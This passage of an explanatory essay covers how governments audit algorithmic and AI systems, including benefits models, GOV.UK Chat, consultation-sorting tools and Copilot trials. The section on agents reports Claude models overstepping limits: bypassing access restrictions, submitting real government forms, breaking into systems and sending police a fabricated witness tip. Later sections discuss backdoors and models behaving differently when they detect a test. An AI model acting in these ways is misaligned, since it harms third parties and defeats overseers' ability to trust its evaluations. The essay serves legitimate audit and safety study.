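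In general, if *g* is the smallest error the auditor wants to catch, the company's work grows with 1/*g*² and the auditor's with 1/*g*. Halving *g* quadruples the company's work and doubles the auditor's.

Honest markers will sometimes disagree about whether a reply settled a letter. Couteau and colleagues have a version that allows for this, but it works only if *g* is more than twice the average disagreement. If honest markers disagree on 5% of letters, the auditor can't use it to catch an error smaller than 10 percentage points.

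She also still has to collect all 8,000 letters herself, because the company could otherwise choose easy ones. She could avoid this by using computer-generated letters. A public lottery draw, held after the company has fixed its model, would determine which letters the generator produces. The company would then mark them once, and any number of auditors could check its marks. But good results on artificial letters may not carry over to real ones, especially those from small groups. The method also assumes that the company can't change the model once it has seen the letters.

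### When a finding goes out of date

The cases, the model and how people use it can all change after an audit, and any of these changes can make the finding wrong. Auditors call this *drift*. For example, a recession may bring new kinds of claimants to a benefits office, or fraudsters may learn which claims get through. Developers may retrain the model. Officials who once read every file may begin to approve the model's flags without reading the files, or the ministry may start using the model for a different benefit.

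Waymo's record has the same difficulty. Its comparison combines all the software versions it has used, because any one version would have too few crashes to analyse. Most of the miles are recent, but the 95% is still an average over many versions rather than a figure for the current one. The way the cars are used can also change. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company evidently acted on something other than crash counts there.

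The standard of comparison can also change. Kalra and Paddock point out that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A driverless car safer than the average car of 1994 might have been more dangerous than the average car of 2013.

Factories have long used *control charts* to notice such changes, and an office can do the same with its hit rate. It plots the rate each month and draws limits at

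*p* ± 3 √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

where *p* is the rate in the original audit and *n* the number of flags in a month. With a hit rate of 30% and 1,000 flags, the limits are about 25.7% and 34.3%. If nothing has changed, a month will fall outside them by luck only about once in 30 years, so a month at 24% deserves an investigation. A slip from 30% to 28% would usually take more than a year to cross the lower limit. The office can catch it sooner by also investigating whenever eight months in a row fall on the same side of the original rate.

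A falling hit rate may mean that the model has got worse or that there is less fraud to find. A chart of flagged claims also can't show a new kind of fraud that the model never flags, so the office needs to repeat its random sample, perhaps once a year. Two samples of 2,000 claims will usually reveal a rise in false claims from 3% to 5%, but reliably detecting a rise to 3.5% would take nearly 20,000 claims each time. If outcomes take months to arrive, the office can meanwhile watch the model's average score, which is available at once and may give an early warning.

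The hardest change to notice is one the supplier makes without telling anyone. Many offices send their data to a model on the supplier's computers and get a score back, so the supplier can replace the model overnight. Suppose it does this after 29,000 clean cases, when the office is almost ready to claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. After another 1,000 clean cases, the office has a record of 30,000, but only the last 1,000 involve the new model. The rule of three works only if the failure rate is the same for every case, so from those 1,000 alone the office can say only that the new model's failure rate is probably below 1 in 333. The older cases may still be relevant if the change was small, but the office can't judge that without knowing what changed.

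An office can detect many silent updates by keeping a few hundred old claims and sending them to the model again each week. If a model that always gives the same answer to the same input scores them differently, somebody has changed it. This check fails if the update doesn't change those scores or if the system can recognise the test claims. A contract can also require the supplier to attach a version number to every score and announce changes in advance. It can require the supplier to keep the old version running for a while too, so that the office can randomly assign each new claim to one of the two versions.

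Even then, the office can detect only large differences soon enough to act on them. With 1,000 flags a month split evenly between the two versions, it would need about two years to tell a hit rate of 8% from one of 9%, and the supplier will probably have updated the model again by then. It could detect a fall from 9% to 3% in about two weeks.

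## Language models and agents in government work

A benefits model only scores claims, but civil servants use a language model for many different tasks, so no single hit rate could cover all its uses. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) studied an AI assistant that Microsoft builds into Word, Outlook and its other office programs. About 300 staff kept diaries for the study, and in about a week they recorded 1,424 uses, including 234 meeting transcripts or summaries, 167 emails, 48 pieces of data analysis and 14 attempts at scheduling.

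Text is also harder to assess than a score or a flag. Two replies to the same letter can both be correct with almost no wording in common, while a well-written reply can omit an essential condition. The same request may get a different reply next time, so one test run isn't enough. The outcome also depends on who reads the reply, since an official may correct a mistake that a citizen would act on. An auditor can make progress by splitting the work into tasks, because some are much easier to check than others.

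### Sorting consultation replies

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 replies. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the replies. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then marks which themes appear in each reply.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the marking on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. It used a measure called the F1 score. *Precision* is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, and *recall* is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. For each answer,

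F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

If the reviewer picks themes A and C and Consult picks only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the F1 score is 0.67. Consult's F1 score averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports a similar result from an evaluation on a review of the water industry, with scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult and 0.74 between human reviewers.

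The benefits comparison is less favourable to Consult than it looks. Reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with, and half of the answers took them 19 seconds or less. Two people who separately edit the same draft will usually end up further from each other than from the draft. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of answers. If two reviewers each did that and their changes were unrelated, both would leave the themes unchanged in only 53% of answers. The real pairs agreed exactly on 65%. Some gap in Consult's favour would therefore appear even if its marking were mediocre.

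Consult's scores on a batch of campaign replies are another reason for caution. In the first round, it scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second round, with one reviewer per answer, it scored 0.86. The Incubator found this encouraging, but the increase may reflect how the answers were reviewed as much as how well the tool performed.

Having people mark the answers without seeing the machine's marks avoids this problem. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a similar tool this way and reported an F1 score of 0.75 on 11 questions. On seven other questions, where reviewers corrected the tool's marks, the score was 0.93. The two tests used different consultations, and the department upgraded its models during the live pilots, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came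 from showing reviewers the marks.

A score near 1 is unrealistic because people disagree about what a reply means. Agreement between people is a practical ceiling, though a good tool can slightly exceed it. If two officials each mark 90% of answers correctly on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree with each other on 82% of answers. A perfect tool would agree with each of them on 90%. Agreement of 99% would mean that the tool was copying the officials' mistakes or that they were copying the tool's.

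Officials mainly want to know which themes are most common, so the ranking is closer to the tool's purpose than the F1 score. In the Consult test, the reviewers' corrections moved the 140 more frequent themes by half a place on average, and none by more than three places.

A theme that the tool misses can't appear in its ranking. When the Department for Transport compared its tool's themes with ones that researchers had written independently, the tool had found 124 of the researchers' 165. Its language models give slightly different themes each time, so the department averaged the results of five runs. About half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the researchers' lists. These may have been real points that the researchers missed, points too minor to list, or points made up by the tool. The test couldn't separate these possibilities because another language model had decided which themes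 matched.

### Answering citizens

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the guidance on the British government's website. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models and became available to users of the government's app in spring 2026. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that an early version was not accurate enough for a government site. Some users of that version dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

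The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%. The test is demanding. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, so many of the failures are answers that deal with only part of a question. But the chatbot gives no answer to 12% of the questions it is supposed to cover. If the 90% refers only to questions it did answer, it accurately answers about 79% of the questions it should cover (0.88 × 0.90).

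An average across all topics can also hide poor accuracy on one of them. LITRG, which campaigns for fair tax treatment of people on low incomes, asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) found accuracy below 90%, though on a much smaller sample. The chatbot correctly explained when someone with bank interest has to file a tax return. It also said that a person who gives a house to their sister owes no capital gains tax, which may be wrong by tens of thousands of pounds. Asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension must repay a winter heating payment, it began with a plain "No". Repayment depends on whether total income is above £35,000, but the advice to check this came later in the answer, where a hurried reader might miss it.

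An auditor should therefore sample separately from each major topic and record how much harm each wrong answer could do. She can't rely on users to judge this, because the person with the generous plan for the house would have left satisfied. The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Those figures seem to come from 45 survey responses (33 and 29 people), so each has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points.

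The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six things the developers measure: whether an answer sticks to the guidance the system retrieved, addresses the question, is factually correct, leaves out anything necessary, or could embarrass the government, and whether performance is consistent. With each change, the developers try to improve at least one of these without making another worse. All six measures cover the chatbot's replies, not whether the person then got childcare money or filled in the right form.

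Claims that a chatbot "handles 90% of enquiries", like the Icelandic figure in the OECD's survey, don't establish how many people got a correct answer. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 enquiries and passes 100 to staff. It has handled 90%, but of the other 900 people, 650 might get a correct answer and act on it, 150 give up or ring the helpline, and 100 act on a wrong answer. The office could raise that figure to 95% by making the link to a human adviser harder to find.

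The OECD also reports that the Icelandic chatbot has significantly reduced phone calls and emails. That is closer to an outcome, but calls and emails also fall when people give up. A better audit would offer the chatbot to a random half of users and compare how many in each half contact the office again about the same problem and how many make mistakes on the form. GOV.UK Chat users sign in with an account, so the government could probably link their questions to records such as their tax files, though some people would reasonably object to this.

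Outsiders can at least test the answers that language models give to citizens' questions. The ODI, a British data institute, has published a set of such questions, CitizenQuery-UK, with code for testing models on them.

### Correcting machine marks with human ones

Expert marking is slow, so developers often have a second language model mark the first one's answers. The Government Digital Service uses both machine and expert marks for GOV.UK Chat. Machine marks are cheap but may be systematically too kind or too harsh. An auditor can correct for this with a fairly small number of human marks:

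estimate = average machine mark on all answers + average of (human mark − machine mark) on a random sample

Suppose a machine marks 10,000 answers and passes 92% of them. Experts then mark 400 of these, picked at random, without seeing the machine's marks (the numbers are invented):

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Machine passes | 340 | 32 |
| Machine fails | 4 | 24 |

The experts fail 32 answers that the machine passed and pass four that it failed. The average difference is (4 − 32)/400, or −7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 85% rather than 92%.

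The experts' marks alone would give 86%, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 2.9 points, which the experts alone could have matched by marking about 550 answers instead of 400. The gain is modest because the machine and the experts disagreed on 9% of the sample. If they had disagreed on only 2%, the corrected estimate would have been as precise as one based on about 2,000 expert marks alone. If the machine's marks were almost unrelated to the experts', using them would make the estimate less precise than the experts' marks alone.

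The correction fails if experts mark only the conversations that a monitoring system has flagged, or if they see the machine's marks and accept some of its mistakes, as Michigan's investigators may have done with fraud flags. The formula also cannot remove the experts' own mistakes.

A correction calculated across all answers may be wrong for one topic, since the machine might grade answers about passports accurately but grade answers about tax far too leniently. The correction also stops being valid when the supplier changes either model. And because it estimates an average, it helps little with rare and dangerous answers, which may not appear among the 400 at all.

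### Summaries, drafts and advice

An auditor can check summaries by grading a random sample against the original documents. Graders should read the original and write down what the summary's reader will need before seeing the summary, because fluent writing makes omissions hard to notice. They can then count the invented statements and the omissions, and separate harmless omissions from harmful ones. In a summary of a housing file, omitting the tenant's previous address is probably fine, but omitting the single fact that she has a violent former partner could get her killed.

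Harmful omissions may be too rare for a small sample to catch. If one summary in 200 contains a harmful omission, graders who read 100 summaries will find none about 61% of the time. The office can improve its chances by sampling more heavily from the cases where an omission would do the most damage, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

An office could also record how heavily staff edit the model's drafts before sending them. This takes little effort, but staff may leave a letter unchanged because it is good or because they did not read it. The Department for Business and Trade found that its staff were inconsistent in checking Copilot's output. It is safer to have experienced officials grade a mix of letters drafted with and without the model, without telling them which is which. Follow-up complaints and overturned decisions can later provide evidence of outcomes.

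Some measures of drafts cover only what is easy to count. The OECD reports that a Korean system for drafting government tenders cut preparation time by 70% and reached 99.9% compliance with procurement rules. Neither figure measures whether the government bought the right software, which compliance with the rules does not guarantee.

Policy advice has no agreed measure of quality. A minister makes a decision once, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the advice, and its effects appear years later, mixed with the effects of other events. Auditors can still check parts of the work. Britain's Parlex, for example, searches parliamentary records for what members have said on a subject, so auditors could test how many of the relevant speeches it finds. They could also check the facts and sums in a briefing, and score any forecasts once the results are known, but these checks would not show that the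 advice was wise. Expert panels can grade briefings, but a panel of economists and a panel of trade unionists might well disagree about which briefing on the minimum wage was better.

### Minutes saved

Governments that evaluate AI office assistants mostly report time saved. The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave Copilot to 20,000 staff. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the newest of three British evaluations, adds a comparison with staff who had no licence.

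| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Across government, 20,000 staff | None | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Work and pensions, 3,549 staff | Survey of 2,535 staff without a licence | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Business and trade, 1,000 staff | Interviews and observed tasks with a few colleagues | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |

The first two figures come from staff surveys. People are poor at estimating how long an email would have taken them without help, and they may overstate the time saved because they want to keep the tool. When the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed its users in February 2025, their licences were due to expire at the end of March, and 77% said they were "extremely interested" in keeping them.

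The department adjusted its figures for people's jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI, so its 19-minute figure is better evidence than the earlier 26-minute one. But the department had handed out licences first come, first served, often through managers or colleagues, and had measured nothing before the trial. The 19-minute figure is also not a measurement of time or of work done.

The Department for Business and Trade also relied on staff estimates, but it accounted for wasted effort more carefully. If an employee thought a report would have taken 40 minutes and finished it in 10 with Copilot, the department counted 30 minutes saved. If she threw the result away, or did the task only because she had Copilot, it counted 10 minutes lost. By this measure, staff using Copilot saved time on writing but lost time on scheduling and making images.

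The evaluation found no evidence that the time saved raised productivity, and colleagues without a Copilot licence hadn't noticed any improvement. Their accounts are weak evidence that productivity didn't improve, since only six of them gave interviews. To check the diaries, the evaluators also observed people doing tasks, but only six with Copilot and five without.

The department could have run a much better test. It gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff to make the group more representative. It could have compared those 300 or so people with similar colleagues who were not selected in the draw, using counts it already keeps, such as letters answered on time, along with blind grades for quality. A comparison of this size would detect only fairly large differences, but the cross-government trial, with 20,000 licences, could have detected much smaller ones.

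Staff may also spend the time they save on something nobody counts. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions said they spent more time on project delivery and strategic planning. That could mean more meetings, or it could be worth more to the public than extra letters.

### Agents that act

A language model that works as an agent opens web pages, runs programs and fills in forms as well as writing text, so it can affect people who never asked it for anything. The Government Digital Service is experimenting with agents that would complete tasks for citizens.

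Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions its Claude models took on other organisations' systems, some run by US government agencies. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

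In the best-documented case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to one about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. On 18 July it sent the police a tip, written as though by a witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model seems to have been producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

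A count of completed tasks could have recorded the tip as a success. A count of broken rules might have missed it too, because the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. A measure chosen in advance could have caught the tip only if somebody had thought of false witness statements before the test began.

In other cases, models failed despite clear instructions. Search Engine Journal describes a test in which Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before finally submitting a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which relays a Bloomberg report, states that Anthropic's agents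 submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, all incomplete.

The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it, and nobody there traced it to an AI model. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in the week of its October report. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police as calling the two-month delay "unacceptable".

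An earlier investigation shows how hard such actions are to find, even when the developer has a complete record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases that were more serious, in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests that it had been told were simulations. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

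The wider search found the four known cases again and nothing else as serious. A search that missed half of such cases would find all four about 6% of the time, so the result suggests that this one catches more than half. That estimate is generous, because all four cases came from tests built by the same partner and may have been unusually alike. Anthropic could learn more by planting invented incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds, as testers of police cameras do with volunteers in a crowd. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would help less with rare events. By the rule of three, even if reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing, about 470,000 others could still contain an incident.

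After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Tests on copies of websites are safer, but a model that recognises the copy may behave differently on the real site.

A public body can make its agents easier to audit by restricting what they can do. If an agent can only change addresses and book appointments, the public body can log every action, then ask a random sample of the people affected whether they wanted it. An agent with unrestricted use of a web browser could affect almost anyone, so the public body wouldn't know whom to ask.

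## What outcomes cannot show about an opaque model

Suppose an outcome audit shows that a benefits model finds more false claims than the old method did, and a random sample and thousands of recent cases confirm the figures. The model is opaque, so nobody knows how it picks out claims. Researchers disagree about how much that matters, and most of the argument has been about medicine.

### The case for trusting results

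Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They have given patients lithium to steady their moods for more than half a century and still aren't sure why it works. Doctors have also acted on plausible theories that were wrong. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove far more tissue than they needed to because they believed this would keep the cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that they were mistaken.

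Human judgment is opaque too. An experienced doctor who decides that a patient is too frail for an operation may be unable to trace how she weighed his age against his heart trouble, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be her actual reasons. If patients can accept drugs and doctors based on their results, they can accept a model on the same terms. Refusing to do so may lead to more deaths. If an opaque model catches 90 of 100 cancers and a readable one catches 85, a hospital that insists on the readable one misses five more cancers.

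Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor is justified in believing an opaque medical model's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The doctor can look for four kinds of evidence: checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether the results depend on some quirk of the model, the model's record in earlier use, and the judgment of experts. An outcome audit mainly supplies the record in earlier use.

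They also doubt that explanations can do the same job. Developers often explain an opaque model with a second program that shows, for example, which features of a mole led to a diagnosis of skin cancer. Someone then has to establish that the second program describes the model correctly, and that program may be just as hard to inspect.

Durán and Jongsma don't think a trustworthy result settles what to do. If a reliable model shows that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor will give antibiotics at once, while another will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In a benefits office, a 60% chance that a claim is false might justify a phone call but not stopping the rent money.

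*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out a weakness in the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, but developers change their models, and the world changes too. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly rates doubtful cancers as more serious in a district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the model still rates those cancers as serious, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone. The patients recover, so nobody notices that the operations were unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal the mistake.

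Durán and Jongsma (2021) replied in *Response to our reviewers* that their list of evidence can be extended, for example with a measure of the uncertainty in a model's results. That is reasonable, but somebody would also have to repeat the checks after the factory closed.

### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build models that people can read from the start when the decisions are important. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial product American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person, and its formula is secret. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts arrests as well as COMPAS does.

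Simplicity also makes mistakes easier to find. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130 facts, and the mistakes are independent, the share of defendants with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

A defendant can check two facts and three rules herself, and a judge can see what the rules leave out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

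Rudin doubts explanations that are added to an opaque model afterwards. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model, and if it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten. It may also match the predictions while misdescribing how the model makes them. For example, ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a recidivism score, with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal record, which differ between racial groups.

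She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning facts such as age or income that fit in a table. Recent comparisons mostly support her. They measure accuracy by AUC, on which random guessing would score 0.5. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested a readable model that adds up separate effects, each of which a person can inspect as a graph. In screening for heart disease, its AUC was 0.843, while four opaque models scored between 0.843 and 0.844. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found that the same kind of readable model had the highest average AUC over 40 datasets, 0.919 against 0.917 for the best opaque model. Two readable models that were more compact scored about 0.911 and 0.905, so making a model very compact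 may reduce its accuracy.

One exception appears in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where an opaque model scored 0.917 and a readable one 0.900. Given 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the opaque model would rank about 17 more of them correctly. In the same study, explanations extracted from the opaque model kept most of its accuracy, which is better than Rudin would expect. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help doctors use a model more accurately.

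The best reply to Rudin is that many of the most useful systems don't work on structured data. Nobody has reduced reading a mammogram or answering a letter to three rules, although Rudin thinks developers can build some readability into models that analyse images. People can also misuse a readable model by mistaking its patterns for causes. Amsterdam's welfare model was readable and still failed its pilot, so an office that can read its model still needs to measure the outcomes.

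For claims, tax returns and school records, a public body can settle much of the dispute by having its developers build a readable model and an opaque one and test both on the same cases. There is little reason to choose the opaque model if the readable one is about as accurate. If the opaque model is much more accurate, the public body has to decide whether the gain is worth the risks that outcome figures can't measure.

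### Right for the wrong reason

In the 1990s, researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was an opaque neural network. A less accurate model, made of readable rules, included the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment more than made up for the extra danger. The researchers decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they chose a simpler model instead.

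Some invented numbers show why ordinary testing would not have caught the problem:

| | Deaths with the care they received | Deaths if treated at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with asthma | 50 | 200 |
| 1,000 patients without asthma | 100 | 120 |

A model trained on hospital records will predict a 5% risk of death for the asthma patients and 10% for the others. When developers test it on records they have held back, those predictions turn out to be right, because the patients in those records went to the same hospitals and received the same care. A model that gave the asthma patients a 20% risk, their actual risk at home, would look badly wrong. But a hospital that used the first model to choose whom to send home would start with the asthma patients, and 150 more of them would die.

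Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model scores better on the test set for learning such patterns. Whether the model is correct depends on its use. A health insurer could use it to forecast deaths under present care, but it would need repair before doctors could use it to choose treatments.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that a later, readable model also rated patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease as lower-risk, presumably because they sought help sooner and got more aggressive treatment. The old rules had not mentioned either condition, so if the researchers had corrected the neural network for asthma alone, they would probably have left two similar errors in place.

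An outcome audit of the model in live use could have found the problem, but only after some patients had died. The audit could also have missed the problem if doctors had ignored the model's advice about asthma patients and kept sending them to intensive care, because few would have died. The error would then have stayed in the model until somebody followed the advice.

Reading a model may not reveal its errors either. The asthma rule stood out because doctors knew that asthma is dangerous. They might have accepted an equally misleading rule about a less familiar blood test. A clear statement of the model's purpose would also have helped. The hospital needed to know who would die *if treated at home*, and it could not learn this from its records for patients it always treated intensively.

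### Conditions that never came up

Suppose a careful audit finds that a benefits model makes mistakes on 2% of claims. The next year, a flood brings in a kind of claim that the model has never processed, and these make up a tenth of the total. If the model gets 40% of them wrong, its overall error rate becomes

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

The audit could not have ruled out the 40%, because it included no such claims. A longer run of clean cases would not have helped, since the rule of three assumes that future cases resemble past ones.

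Someone who knows how a model works can sometimes predict what it will do in new conditions. For example, Europe's physical weather model beat AI models on record-breaking weather, and its equations hold in record heat just as they do on an ordinary day.

Even a list of the model's inputs can help an auditor. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) describes a lending model that relies on the quality of applicants' clothes. Well-dressed people tend to have higher incomes, so the model might do well on past loans. But once applicants found out, they could borrow a suit to get approved. An auditor who saw clothes among the inputs would reject the model before it led to losses.

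People also search for a model's weaknesses, so the cases that arrive after launch may cause more failures than a random selection would. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that nobody can try every possible input to an AI system, and that ordinary test sets are unreliable at finding failures that people provoke on purpose. One such failure is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. An office could process ordinary letters for decades without coming across the trigger, even though the person who planted it could use it on the first day.

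### Models that behave differently under test

American truck engines in the 1990s had to meet an emissions limit in a laboratory test. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) explains that the test averaged emissions measured at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road, their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which also made them dirtier.

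The US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* cites an estimate that the extra pollution equalled that of 65 million more cars a year, and says it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. Volkswagen later used a similar trick for nearly seven years. Its cars passed laboratory tests but emitted more than 40 times the permitted level of pollution on the road.

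In *The Law of the Test*, their longer study of the truck engines, Coglianese and Nash argue that a rule that lets firms choose their own methods also encourages them to find ways to pass the test without serving its purpose. Regulators therefore have to keep looking for evasion. Volkswagen's deception became known after researchers in West Virginia put portable monitors in its cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

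A language model might behave differently under test even if nobody programmed it to. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Needham and colleagues that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though less well than people could. This ability can distort test results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that its simulated actions have no consequences.

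Researchers are less sure how often recognising a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that checked 25 models for signs of strategic behaviour under observation and found a gap of more than 1% in only five. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

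The possible distortion is simple to calculate but hard to correct. If a model recognises a share *r* of the test cases, and its failure rate is *t* on those and *u* otherwise, then

measured failure rate = *r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

With *r* at 60%, *t* at 2% and *u* at 10%, the auditor measures 5.2%, about half the rate in real use. She can't calculate the 10% from the 5.2% unless she knows both *r* and *t*.

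Outcome audits have an advantage here because they can use real cases. A public body can log everything the model does and let the auditor draw a sample afterwards, when neither the model nor its supplier can change the answers. The model could be sure of passing only if it behaved well on every case. This doesn't help before launch, when only tests are available, and it won't catch failures too rare to appear in the sample.

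### Reasons owed to one person

An error rate describes a group. If a model is right about 95% of claimants, the other 5% still need a way to show that it was wrong about them, and the overall accuracy rate doesn't help them do that.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data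 would have changed the result.

The firm had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that the firm must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the secret against the customer's right. It did not order the firm to publish the algorithm. Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even if an official makes the final decision. In practice, this right can't apply to benefits models before December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to apply to them.

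American teachers won a similar argument on different legal grounds. Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers by comparing their pupils' improvement on tests with what the software predicted. The district used these scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The company kept its method secret, and neither the teachers nor an expert they hired, who had limited access to the software, could recalculate the scores. The district also refused to correct mistakes promptly, because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change other teachers' scores.

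In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He rejected their separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. He therefore treated the right to check a score as separate from the general quality of the scoring. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

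Kroll doubts that an individual right to an explanation is much of a remedy. An explanation can't show a person whether the system treats her whole group unfairly, and it may not help her understand her own case any better. He would rather make controllers publish their assumptions, their choices, and their evidence that the system is fit for its purpose. This seems right for finding general faults, but it would not have helped a Houston teacher whose file listed the wrong pupils. She needed to see the data and have somebody redo the calculation.

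An office can provide some of this even for an opaque model. It can keep the data and the version of the model behind each decision, so it can reproduce the score later. It can also change one fact at a time and run the model again. A claimant might learn, for instance, that she would not have been flagged if the office had recorded her rent correctly, but she still wouldn't know why the model gives rent so much weight.

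### Auditing by questions

Auditors can use the same method. An outcome audit is limited to cases that occurred, but an auditor who can query a model can invent cases. She could have run the pneumonia model on the same patient with and without asthma, and found the strange pattern in seconds.

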